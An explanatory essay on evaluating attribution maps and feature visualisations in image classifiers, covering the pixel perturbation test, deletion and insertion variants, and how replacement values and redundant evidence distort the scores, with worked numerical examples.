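# The pixel perturbation test and activity maximisation as tools for evaluating attribution maps and feature visualisations

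## What the two tools do and what they are asked to show

The pixel perturbation test and activity maximisation are two procedures from interpretability research, which studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Both were developed around image classifiers, which assign labels such as "gazelle" to pictures. The pixel perturbation test (also known as pixel flipping, region perturbation or the deletion test) starts from an attribution map, which gives every pixel of one picture a score meant to measure how much it contributed to the output. The tester removes the highest-scoring pixels first and records how far the classifier's output falls. The output should fall quickly if the map has identified the pixels that matter. Activity maximisation, which most papers call activation maximisation, searches for an input that makes a chosen part of the network as active as possible.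 People then interpret the resulting image as a picture of what that part detects.

People use both to find out what a classifier actually relies on. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) mentions a clinician who wants to know whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer looking for the spurious feature behind an error. A wrong explanation can lead the clinician to trust a diagnosis for the wrong reasons and the developer to fix something that didn't cause the error.

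### Classifiers, units and gradients

A digital picture is a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel, or three for a colour image. An image classifier is a function that turns this list into one number per class, called the class score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) studied a network with 1,000 classes, trained on about 1.2 million images. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Many networks then apply a softmax function, which converts the raw scores, or logits, into positive numbers that add up to one, so that people can treat them as probabilities. It matters whether one studies the scores or the probabilities, because the probability of "gazelle" can rise when only the scores of the other classes have changed.

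Inside, the function is a stack of layers, and each layer consists of neurons. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, write out the arithmetic of one neuron:

a_j = σ( Σ_i a_i · w_ij + b_j )

Neuron j multiplies the output a_i of each neuron below it by a weight w_ij, adds up the products and a constant b_j, and passes the sum through a simple function σ. The result a_j is the neuron's activation. A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and constants, which then stay fixed.

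A unit is the part of the network someone chooses to study. It may be a neuron, a channel (a group of neurons that apply the same small filter at every position in the image), a class score, or a direction in a layer's activations (a fixed weighted combination of them).

The gradient of an output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output changes when that pixel's value changes by a tiny amount and all other pixels stay the same. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradient for every pixel in one backward pass through the network. Simonyan and colleagues motivate using the gradient to measure a pixel's importance with a linear model, where the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels. Each pixel's gradient is then its weight, and a large weight means the pixel is important. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates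 it, with the gradients at that image as its weights.

The gradient only describes how the output changes close to the input, so it can be zero for a feature that the output depends on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, although the output depends only on x.

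### Attribution maps

An attribution method takes a model, an image and a class, and returns an attribution map. Other names for the map are heatmap and saliency map. There are dozens of methods, and five of them come up again and again:

- Plain gradients: Simonyan and colleagues score each pixel by the size of its gradient, taking the largest of the three values in a colour image.
- Integrated gradients: Sundararajan and colleagues move in a straight line from a neutral image, such as an all-black one, to the real image, average each pixel's gradient along the way and multiply it by the change in the pixel's value, so that the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs.
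- Layer-wise relevance propagation: Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, pass the output score backwards from layer to layer until it reaches the pixels, splitting it among neurons while keeping the total constant.
- Grad-CAM: Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, add up the activation grids of the last convolutional layer, weight each grid by its average gradient and keep only the positive part, which gives a coarse map (14 by 14 cells in the networks they used).
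- SmoothGrad: Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, add random noise to the image many times over and average the maps of the noisy copies.

These methods do not all measure the same quantity. Samek and colleagues point out that a gradient indicates which changes would make a picture more or less car-like, not which parts of the picture are evidence for a car. Two maps of the same prediction can therefore disagree even if neither contains a calculation error.

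### Feature visualisations

An attribution map is computed for a single prediction. Activity maximisation produces an image for a unit, called a feature visualisation, which doesn't depend on any particular photograph. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah and colleagues describe attribution and feature visualisation as the main threads of interpretability research.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace the idea behind activity maximisation to neuroscience in the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a certain orientation. For artificial networks, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, used optimisation instead of a set of test images. Simonyan and colleagues then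 applied this method to the class scores of a large image classifier, in the same paper that contains their gradient maps. They note that a gradient map is specific to an image, unlike the optimised picture.

Nguyen and colleagues list several problems with simply looking up the photographs that activate a unit most. The collection may lack the most informative images, and photographs contain irrelevant detail. If a photograph of a bird on a branch activates the unit, we can't tell from it whether the unit responded to the bird or the branch. An image that optimisation builds from scratch should, with luck, contain less irrelevant detail. The search returns a single image, the one with the highest activation it could find. People take this image as a description of the unit in general because the search ranges over every possible arrangement of pixels, but they are inferring the unit's behaviour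 on all other images from one example, and that inference can fail.

### One tool grades explanations and the other makes them

Samek and colleagues devised their test because several methods were producing heatmaps and nobody had an objective way to choose between them. They illustrate the problem with three maps of a handwritten "3". The first is random. The second marks the whole digit, which is no use as an explanation because it does not show what separates a "3" from an "8" or a "9". The third marks the horizontal bar and the empty space on the left where an "8" would have a stroke. A human judge would probably pick the third, but human judges bring their own idea of what a "3" is. The perturbation test uses the classifier's output instead of human judgement. It accepts a pixel ranking from any method and summarises the result in a number, commonly the average fall in the output over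 all removal steps (AOPC).

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus explained a classifier's output by covering parts of the image and watching the output to find which parts mattered. Samek and colleagues later used this kind of intervention to grade explanations made by other methods.

Activity maximisation grades nothing. It makes an explanation, and someone then has to find out whether that explanation is any good. What confuses matters is that the procedure also delivers a number, the activation that the final image reaches, and it is tempting to read this as a quality score. All it certifies is that the search went well. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that strongly activates the "bell pepper" output of a classifier, and that the classifier duly labels "bell pepper", while people see only high-frequency noise. To get recognisable pictures,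 researchers add an image prior, a constraint that keeps the image close to natural ones, and a constraint can only lower the highest activation on offer. Anyone who ranked feature visualisations by activation would therefore tend to prefer the illegible ones. (The noise image is still a fact about the unit, and a rather interesting one. It just doesn't tell anybody what the unit does with photographs.)

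### What it means for a model to rely on something

A model relies on a feature if changing that feature, on inputs the model ordinarily receives, changes the output. The output may be a class score or the final decision, and the score can change without changing the decision. Detecting reliance sometimes requires changing several features together, because one may substitute for another. For example, if a picture contains two cats, painting over either one may leave the "cat" score unchanged, while painting over both lowers it.

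In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) distinguish a feature's importance to a specific model from its informativeness in the dataset. They note that a model may use only some of the informative features, or may use uninformative ones when it has overfitted. For example, if most photographs of cows in a collection show grass, then grass is informative about cows, which we can establish by counting, without a classifier. To test whether a given classifier relies on the grass, we can replace it with sand and see whether the score changes.

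A map's faithfulness also has little to do with how plausible people find it. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) use a linear model that reads handwritten digits. Each pixel's contribution is exactly its weight times its value, so a faithful map can be calculated directly. They altered the weights on the top-left corner pixel so that it made the largest contribution to every class. This raised all the class scores by the same amount, so accuracy stayed at 79.51%. They then applied the pointing game, a popular test that checks whether the highest-scoring pixel of a map lies on the object. The score dropped from 100% to 0%, although the map was as faithful as before. In a second experiment, they took an untrained network that classified 0.1% of ordinary test images correctly. After they changed the images too slightly for people to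 notice, the network classified 99.96% correctly. A faithful explanation of those answers would have to highlight changes that people cannot see, so it would look absurd to them.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, whether or not people find it plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that explanations may never meet a yes-or-no standard of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues observe that a set of highlighted features can be read as claiming either that the output depends on these features or that they suffice for it. In the example of the two cats, one cat suffices for the output, but the output does not depend on it. Shanklin and colleagues also reconstruct eight existing measures and show that such measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In its usual form,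 the perturbation test checks dependence, as reliance requires under the definition above, but it omits that definition's condition about ordinary inputs.

### No answer key, and unfamiliar inputs

For ordinary models, no correct attribution map is available to grade others against, as Smilkov and colleagues and Gevaert and colleagues both say. Nobody specifies which features a network should use. Training adjusts a very large number of weights until the network predicts the right labels, whatever features it comes to use. Outlines that people draw around objects can't serve as the correct map, because they show where the object is, not which parts of the image the classifier used.

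Even full knowledge of the function would not settle the attribution scores. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), as the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3) and the output goes from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit. The Shapley method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could switch to their new values, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it somewhat subjective to prefer one answer, even though the function is fully known. Researchers can partly address this problem by building models with planted features, where they know at least which features the model uses. For everything else, they have to intervene and observe the output.

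Intervention causes distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model is tested on and those it was trained on. A photograph with a few hundred pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the usual training set. Sundararajan and colleagues objected early on that the score may drop simply because the network has never had such an input before, and Gevaert and colleagues add that the sharp edges of the masked pixels can push a network into arbitrary outputs. Wang and Wang saw a similar problem with VGG-16, a standard classifier, whose scores fell faster when they removed pixels in random order than when they followed the order Grad-CAM gave. Few people would conclude that a random map explains the network better. My best guess is that scattered holes do more damage than one compact hole, but the curves alone cannot confirm it.

 

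Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish between artefacts of altering the image, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. They therefore turned to axioms, properties that any reasonable method should have, such as giving no credit to an input on which the function does not depend. Axioms rule out some methods but, as the Shapley example shows, more than one method can satisfy them.

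Distribution shift is more severe in activity maximisation than in the perturbation test. The perturbation test starts with a real photograph and alters it step by step, whereas activity maximisation usually starts with noise or a blank image and follows the gradient. Without an image prior, nothing in the procedure steers the search towards images like those the network was trained on.

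## How the pixel perturbation test scores an attribution map

To run the test, one needs a trained classifier, a picture and an attribution map that ranks the locations in the picture. A location can be a single pixel or a small square of pixels. The tester then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the untouched picture and record the score of the class that the map explains.
2. Overwrite the highest-ranked location with a replacement value, such as black, the mean colour or random noise.
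3. Run the classifier on the altered picture and record the score again.
4. Overwrite the next location in the ranking, leave the earlier ones overwritten, and carry on until every location is gone or a fixed number of steps is up.
5. Average the falls in the score over all steps, then do the same for many pictures and average over those too.

The test uses only the order in which a map ranks the locations. A map that scores two pixels 0.9 and 0.1 gets the same result as one that scores them 0.51 and 0.49, so the test can't show whether the first pixel matters nine times as much as the second.

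Samek and colleagues write the order as a list of locations r_1, r_2, …, r_L and define the altered pictures recursively:

x_0 = x

x_k = g(x_(k−1), r_k), for k = 1, …, L

Here x is the original picture and g is whatever procedure wipes out the information at a location. They call this order "most relevant first" (MoRF). If f is the class score, the area over the perturbation curve is

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σ_(k=0…L) [ f(x_0) − f(x_k) ] ⟩

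The angle brackets stand for the average over all pictures. The term for k = 0 is always zero because nothing has changed yet, but it still counts as a term, so the divisor is L + 1. A high AOPC means the score fell early and stayed low.

### An example by hand

For example, a classifier might score an image with four pixels, a, b, c and d, as f = 5a + 3b + c + 0d. All four pixels have the value 1, so the score starts at 9. Replacing the pixels with 0 one at a time, in the order a, b, c, d, gives the scores 9, 4, 1, 0 and 0, including the starting score. The drops from the starting score are 0, 5, 8, 9 and 9, which add up to 31. Dividing by five gives an AOPC of 6.2.

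In the reverse order, the scores are 9, 9, 8, 5, 0, and the AOPC is 2.8. A random order removes a quarter of the total score per step on average, so its expected AOPC is 4.5, halfway between the AOPCs of the forward and reverse orders. Without this random baseline, it would be hard to tell whether 2.8 is bad or merely modest.

Stopping early changes what the test checks. If the tester removes only one pixel, every order that begins with pixel a gets the same AOPC of 2.5, even if it puts the useless pixel d second. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that most studies remove every pixel, but some stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%.

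### Flipped digits

The test grew out of a smaller experiment in the paper that introduced layer-wise relevance propagation. Bach and colleagues used handwritten digits in which nearly every pixel is either black (1) or white (−1), and flipped a pixel by multiplying its value by −1. They used 1,011 threes and 983 fours from the test set, and a network that classified 99.2% of digits correctly. The score of the correct digit fell sharply when they flipped the pixels with the highest positive relevance first, but very slowly when they started with the pixels whose relevance was closest to zero.

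Bach and colleagues also flipped only the high-scoring pixels outside the written digit, and the score again fell fast. Flipping the highest-scoring pixels of a "3" turned it into an "8". Because blank pixels could matter this much, they chose not to grade their maps against outlines of the digits.

A flip adds information as well as removing it, because a blank pixel that turns into ink is evidence for a different digit. The digits were also an easy case because Bach and colleagues had trained the network with 10% salt-and-pepper noise, which sets random pixels to black or white. Its training images therefore already contained stray flipped pixels. Pixels in photographs have no natural opposite value to flip to. Bach and colleagues expected a grey box to mask a flower well but do little to hide a grey road or a koala's fur.

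### The 2015 comparison

Samek and colleagues extended the idea to colour photographs by letting g be any local disturbance of any region. In their experiments, g replaced every pixel in a 9 by 9 square with a random value from a uniform distribution. They reasoned that a region is highly relevant if overwriting it in arbitrary ways lowers the score, so they didn't want a replacement tailored to a particular kind of content.

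They used 5,040 pictures from each of three datasets: ILSVRC2012, which contains mostly objects, and SUN397 and MIT Places, which contain scenes. For every picture they computed the maps for the class that the network predicted, whether or not it was right, so the test needed no labels. They then overwrote the first 100 squares, or 15.7% of the picture, with random noise, and repeated this ten times to even out the randomness. As a control, they overwrote squares in random order. Two configurations took about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation, which is partly why they didn't use more pictures.

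Of the three methods compared, relevance propagation had the highest AOPC on all three datasets. Deconvolution, which runs the output signal backwards through the network's filters and discards negative signals on the way, came second and was clearly better than random order. Plain gradients came last.

All five authors had also helped invent relevance propagation. They argue that the test doesn't favour their method, because nothing in it depends on the rule that relevance must add up to the output score. That seems right about the formula, but they could still have chosen a design under which their method happened to look good. Other people's replications are therefore stronger evidence here than the original ranking.

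On SUN397, gradient maps scored below random order, meaning that overwriting squares at random lowered the class score more than following the map did. On MIT Places, the same classifier's gradient maps were clearly better than random, at least over the first steps. Samek and colleagues explain the difference by the training data. The classifier was trained on MIT Places, so the SUN397 pictures were unlike its training set even before any squares were overwritten. A gradient describes how the score varies close to a picture, and training had done little to shape the function around the SUN397 pictures. Relevance propagation and deconvolution suffer less from this, they say, because they capture more global features.

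They also point out that a gradient gives a specific direction in which to change each pixel, whereas noise changes it in any direction. This may well explain why gradients did poorly overall, but it applies equally to both scene datasets, so it can't explain the difference between them. The training-data explanation can account for that difference, but it is still a conjecture because the two datasets may differ in other ways too.

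AOPC depends on the network and the pictures as well as on the map. Samek and colleagues computed it at successive stages of training on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, and found that it correlated with the network's accuracy. A difference in AOPC between two networks is therefore weak evidence of which one has the better maps.

### Deletion, insertion and other variants

The best-known variants come from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*. RISE is an attribution method that covers a picture with thousands of random masks and scores each pixel by the average class probability when that pixel is visible. To evaluate it, Petsiuk and colleagues defined two measures:

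- Deletion sets pixels to a constant value, most relevant first, until nothing is left. The result is the area *under* the curve of the class probability, so lower is better.
- Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the picture and restores the original pixels, most relevant first. The result is again the area under the curve, and now higher is better.

Deletion reverses the sign of the 2015 test, so a lower score is better. If both tests record the same output at the same steps, AOPC equals the starting score minus the average height of the deletion curve. In the four-pixel example, the order a, b, c, d gives an average height of 2.8 and an AOPC of 6.2, which add up to the starting score of 9.

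On ImageNet photographs and the network ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, against 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. RISE's insertion score was worse on VGG16, an older network, which fits Petsiuk and colleagues' statement that the values are better for ResNet50, as one would expect from the better classifier. But its deletion score was lower, and therefore better, on VGG16 (0.098), possibly because a classifier that is less confident to begin with has less area under its curve, whatever the map.

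Other testers remove the *least* relevant locations first (LeRF). With a good map, the score stays high for as long as possible, giving a large area under the curve. This test is equivalent to insertion if both use the same replacement value, because inserting the top ten pixels into an empty picture produces the same picture as deleting all the others. The insertion curve is then the LeRF curve read backwards, and the areas are equal. Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant for deletion and a blur for insertion, so this equality no longer holds, and the choice of replacement itself affects the scores.

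People disagree about whether insertion is worth running. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts from the real picture and at first stays close to it, while insertion starts from an arbitrary one. Its experiments also suggest that insertion rewards more spread-out maps. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) argues similarly, adding that the first few steps largely determine either score. In insertion, the picture looks least like a photograph during those steps. But deletion also passes through nearly empty pictures in its last steps, so the same concern is a reason to stop deletion early.

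Some testers subtract one area from the other, LeRF minus MoRF or insertion minus deletion. In the four-pixel example, this gives 6.2 − 2.8 = 3.4 for the best order and −3.4 for the worst. A random order has an expected difference of zero for any classifier, because its reverse is also a random order, and this makes zero a convenient baseline.

The test can also record accuracy, the share of pictures that the classifier still gets right, instead of the class score. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) does this for both insertion and deletion. Accuracy is closer to what users care about, but it loses information. Suppose that a rival class has a fixed score of 4.5 in the four-pixel example. Removing pixel a takes the score from 9 to 4 and changes the decision, so later removals cannot lower accuracy any further. All six orders that begin with a then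 get the same accuracy curve. Wang and Wang's strange result, in which random order beat Grad-CAM, also appeared in the accuracy curve as well as in the score curve.

### What researchers use now

Papers from 2026 still use the test in most of these forms. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) introduces an attribution method for VMamba, a network that scans a picture as four sequences, and scores it by the difference of the two areas. Kakati and Puhan tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that they had not used to tune it. At each step, they replaced 10% of the pixels with the mean colour and recorded the raw class score (the logit). On the smaller of two networks, their method reached a difference of 4.16, against 3.88 for a version of relevance propagation and 0.01 for random order. Integrated gradients with a mean-colour starting image reached 0.42, and its difference was zero or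 negative on 42% of the pictures.

Kakati and Puhan rank pixels by the absolute value of the attribution, so they remove pixels with strongly negative attributions early. Those pixels count against the class, so removing them should raise its score. Samek and colleagues rank by the signed value and remove those pixels last. For a method that produces negative values, the two rules can give quite different curves from the same map.

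*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski et al., 2026) uses the word "deletion" for two opposite procedures. In one experiment, the top-ranked pixels are covered first and a lower score is better. The paper's method scores 0.257 on this test and 0.822 on insertion. In another, pixels are removed from least to most relevant, up to 90% of the image, and a higher score is better. By the argument above, this second procedure is close to an insertion test. Comparing "deletion scores" across papers without checking the removal order may therefore rank the methods in reverse.

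Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, report deletion and insertion separately, in steps of 1% of the pixels. For very large images, such as tissue slides, they space the steps logarithmically, because the relevant evidence may occupy less than 0.01% of the image and would fall entirely within the first 1% step. As controls, they include a random map and a blob in the centre of the image, both of which ignore the classifier.

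On VGG16, the random control map had a deletion score of 0.090, better than 11 of the 13 perturbation-based methods in the comparison, including RISE (0.115). On insertion, all 13 beat it by a wide margin. Both results would follow if scattered holes do more damage than compact ones, because a random map leaves scattered holes in both tests. The centre blob, also a control, scored 0.576 on insertion with ResNet-50, ahead of two real attribution methods, presumably because photographers tend to put the object in the middle. A method that beats only random order on insertion may therefore be doing no more than marking the middle of the image.

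Each of the three papers uses the test to promote its own attribution method, as Petsiuk and colleagues did in 2018. Wang and Wang complained in 2022 that many of the metrics began as by-products of new methods.

### Two copies of the same evidence

The test can go wrong even without unfamiliar pictures, the main suspected cause of the failures so far. For example, a classifier might have three inputs, a, b and c, and the score f = 4 max(a, b) + c. All inputs start at 1, which gives a score of 5, and the replacement value is 0. Every combination of zeros and ones is a legitimate input, and the formula gives the correct output for each.

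Deleting a doesn't change the score, because b is still 1 and the maximum stays the same. Inserting a alone into an empty picture raises the score from 0 to 4. So a is less important than c when measured by deletion but more important when measured by insertion, because c changes the score by 1 in both cases.

Since a and b are interchangeable, there are only three distinct orders to test:

| Order | Score during deletion | AOPC (higher is better) | Score during insertion | Average score during insertion (higher is better) |
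|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 5, 5, 1, 0 | 2.25 | 0, 4, 4, 5 | 3.25 |
| a, c, b | 5, 5, 4, 0 | 1.50 | 0, 4, 5, 5 | 3.50 |
| c, a, b | 5, 4, 4, 0 | 1.75 | 0, 1, 5, 5 | 2.75 |

The order a, c, b is the worst of the three for deletion and the best for insertion. The tester has to remove both copies of the evidence in succession to lower the score quickly, but inserting one copy is enough to raise it quickly, so the second can be left until last. Both results are correct, because deletion tests dependence and insertion tests sufficiency. When evidence is redundant, no single order is best for both.

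Taking the difference of the areas doesn't resolve the problem. The difference is 0.5 for a, b, c, 0 for a, c, b and −0.5 for c, a, b, so the second order, which has the best insertion score, scores the same as random guessing.

Covering each input on its own and noting how far the score falls gives 0 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c, and so the order c, a, b. This map is an accurate record of single removals, but its AOPC of 1.75 is below the average over all orders, about 1.83. A result below random, like the one for gradients on SUN397, therefore doesn't by itself show that the inputs were unfamiliar or that the attribution method made an error. The Shapley method would give 2, 2 and 1, and so the order a, b, c, which does best on deletion. But the function 2a + 2b + c would get the same scores, even though deleting a alone does lower its output, because one number per pixel can't express "either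 a or b".

Real pictures contain many such copies. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and Petsiuk and colleagues found that blurring small regions hardly affected a good classifier, which could usually fill in the missing detail from the surroundings. Removing whole squares, as Samek and colleagues did, helps when the copies are side by side. If a and b are in the same square, the score drops from 5 to 1 in a single step. Removing squares doesn't help when the copies are far apart, as with two cats at opposite ends of a sofa.

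Samek and colleagues found a much smaller gap between the attribution methods and random order on the two scene datasets than on the object pictures. They thought this was because cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere. If a kitchen is recognisable from the stove, the sink or the cupboards, correctly ranking the stove first adds little to a map's score.

Redundant evidence can also cause errors in the methods that produce the maps. Danese and colleagues save computing time by dividing a picture into regions and examining in detail only those whose removal changes the score. They acknowledge that redundant evidence can make a region look unimportant even though it contributes to the prediction. If two regions contain the same evidence, the map can miss both, and a deletion test that follows the map will remove them only late in the order.

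Trędowicz and colleagues instead search for a small set of pixels that is enough to preserve the output. When they kept the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest by interpolation, ViT-B/16 still gave the target class an average probability of 74.2%. The other 90% was largely dispensable as long as the top 10% was there, but it may still have contained evidence that the top 10% made redundant.

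Testing more combinations would resolve some of these cases. In the three-input example, deleting a and b together causes a drop of 4 points, while deleting either alone causes no drop. But the number of combinations doubles with each added location. A hundred squares have about 10^30 combinations, and a single removal order includes 101 of them.

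## How the choice of replacement pixels changes the score

A tester can replace a pixel but cannot delete it, because a convolutional classifier slides small filters over the whole image and needs a value at every position. Even blacking out a pixel gives it a new value. Every fall in the score therefore depends on both the original pixel and its replacement.

### Black against grey

For example, suppose that a classifier reads two pixels, a and b, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and computes the score

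f = 5(1 − a) + 3b

A dark a and a bright b both count as evidence for the class. In the picture under test, a = 0 and b = 1, so the score is 8. The cost of overwriting a pixel is the amount by which the score falls:

| Replacement value | Cost of overwriting a | Cost of overwriting b | Order with the higher AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | 3 | b, a |
| Grey (0.5) | 2.5 | 1.5 | a, b |
| White (1) | 5 | 0 | a, b |

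When the replacement is black, pixel a looks useless because it is already black and overwriting it changes nothing. The order b, a gets an AOPC of 2, and a, b gets 1. When the replacement is grey, b, a gets 1.83 and a, b gets 2.17. The ranking reverses at a replacement value of 0.375, and the tester can't determine from the classifier which side of that value to choose.

The grey test measures how much it matters that a is black rather than grey. The black test replaces a with the colour it already has, so it measures no effect. Distribution shift plays no part in this, as in the example with two copies of the same evidence.

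If a model's output is a weighted sum of the pixels, replacing pixel i lowers the output by w_i(x_i − r_i), where w_i is the pixel's weight, x_i its original value and r_i the replacement value. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) use this linear case in *Back to the Baseline* to show that the choice of replacement determines which attribution methods score best. When the replacement is black, the drop is weight times original value, so methods that rank pixels by this product get the best possible deletion score. In a linear model, these include RISE and integrated gradients with a black starting image. By the same formula, integrated gradients with a grey starting image would get the best possible score when the replacement is grey.

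Picard and colleagues then consider adding random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel instead of overwriting it. The change in score then depends on the pixel's weight but not its original value, and they conclude that plain gradients perform best. Their proof appears to contain a sign error. Adding a positive amount to a pixel with a positive weight raises the score, so the score falls fastest if the tester starts with the most negative weights, the reverse of the order they give. Their broader point still holds, because the best order under added noise depends only on the weights, while the best order when pixels are replaced with black also depends on the pixel values.

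### Missingness bias

Real networks, unlike the two-pixel classifier, can also misclassify the altered pictures. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and ran ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on the results. The more squares they covered, the more often the network predicted one of a few classes, such as crossword puzzle, maze and carton. It classified a flatworm with black squares scattered over it as a crossword puzzle, which the pattern of squares resembles. Jain and colleagues use the term missingness bias for this effect, in which the blacked-out squares themselves push the network towards certain classes and it makes less use of the rest of the picture.

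With a strong enough bias, the score falls quickly whichever squares the tester removes. ResNet-50 changed its answers rapidly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant squares first. Once they had covered a quarter of the picture, its answers were largely unrelated to its original one. Filling the squares with the mean colour, a random colour for each picture or a random colour for each pixel gave similar results. Blur reduced the bias, and so did very large squares, which fits the suspicion that scattered holes do more damage than compact ones.

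They also checked whether the test could still tell a good map from a bad one. They used LIME, an attribution method that switches parts of a picture on and off at random and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. For each network they compared four maps:

- the network's own LIME map
- the map of an identical network trained from a different random start
- the map of a network with a different architecture
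- a random map

Removing the top-ranked squares changed ResNet-50's answers at about the same rate for all four. This doesn't show whether the LIME maps were good, because LIME had itself used blacked-out squares to make them. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different replacement colours, the top-ranked squares agreed across colours barely more than randomly chosen squares would.

Vision transformers can be tested without replacement pixels. A vision transformer cuts the picture into squares and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the square's position. It then processes the tokens as a set, which can have any size. The tester can therefore discard the tokens of the removed squares and pass on the rest, which keep their original positions.

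When tokens were dropped, the small transformer ViT-S still gave its original answer even with large parts of the picture missing. As one would hope, removing the squares ranked highest by its own LIME map changed its answers fastest, followed by those ranked highest by its twin's map, while the ResNet map and the random map had little effect.

ViT-S was not trained on incomplete sets of tokens either, so dropping them could also cause a distribution shift. Jain and colleagues therefore trained another transformer with half the squares missing at random, and it behaved much like the original. The same treatment changed ResNet-50 a great deal. (ROAR, or Remove And Retrain, is a test based on such retraining.) A transformer with blacked-out squares also showed much less bias than ResNet-50, though more than one with dropped tokens, so part of the improvement comes from the architecture. Dropping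 tokens works only for transformers and only for whole squares, so testing a map pixel by pixel, or explaining a convolutional network, still requires replacement pixels.

### What each replacement removes and adds

Picard and colleagues ask two things of a replacement. It should remove the information at the chosen location, and it should not make the picture too unfamiliar to the model. The common choices compare roughly as follows:

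| Replacement value | What it removes | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Everything, except where the picture was already black | Holes with hard edges |
| Mean colour | Everything, except where the picture was already close to the mean | Flat patches, usually less stark than black ones |
| Random noise | Nearly everything | A grainy texture that most photographs lack |
| Blur | Fine detail, while colour and rough shape remain | Little, unless the blur is strong |
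| Inpainting from neighbouring pixels | Whatever the neighbours don't predict | Smooth smears with few edges |
| Content from a generative model | Whatever the generative model doesn't restore | Sometimes objects that were never there |

Blur is a convenient case because one setting, its radius, controls both how much it removes from a picture and how much it adds that is foreign. Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, point out that a slight blur adds almost nothing foreign but hardly removes anything, while a very strong one leaves something close to a single colour. They chose a radius of 14 for ResNet-50 because they required its accuracy to drop to zero on completely blurred pictures. With a radius of 10, Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell by eye what completely blurred pictures showed.

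Brocki and Chung also estimated how much of the fall in accuracy comes from artefacts of the blur and how much from lost information. They blurred each picture again, using the map of another picture chosen at random. Because that map marks the wrong pixels, blurring its top-ranked pixels should destroy about as much information as blurring its bottom-ranked ones. Any difference in accuracy between the two orders is then due to artefacts. Adding this difference to the accuracy lost when they blurred the least relevant pixels of the correct map gives an upper limit on the artefacts' share.

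The score was the area above the accuracy curve over the first 20% of pixels. SmoothGrad scored 0.060, of which artefacts could explain at most 0.002. Plain gradients scored 0.038, with at most 0.004 from artefacts, and a random order scored 0.021, with at most 0.008. The ranking of these three therefore stays the same after allowing for artefacts, at least for this blur. The calculation assumes that artefacts lower accuracy as much when the map comes from another picture as when it is the picture's own, but a smudge across a dog's face may well lower accuracy more than one across the lawn behind it.

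*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) filled the gaps with a simple form of inpainting to avoid hard edges. Integrated gradients still produced by far the steepest fall in the score at first, but the fall then stalled. The paper links this to adversarial examples, in which small changes make a network give a wrong answer although people would still recognise the object. Inpainting evidently doesn't rule out this effect.

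A diffusion model, which generates realistic images, can fill the gaps more convincingly, but Picard and colleagues object that it may restore the evidence that the tester removed. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map ranks the snow first, so the tester removes it, and the diffusion model fills the gap with new snow to match the rest of the scene. The classifier's score hardly changes, so the faithful map gets a poor result. If the tester then removes the dog, the diffusion model may fill that space with snow too, which adds evidence for "husky".

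### Separating the test from the replacement

One could try to grade the replacements before using them to grade maps. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) remove regions in random order and average the probability of the original class over the resulting curve. They call this average the R-OMS score, for "reference-out-of-model-scope". It requires no attribution map and is the same as the score of a random control map in the perturbation test. A high score means the network can still recognise the class from the altered picture.

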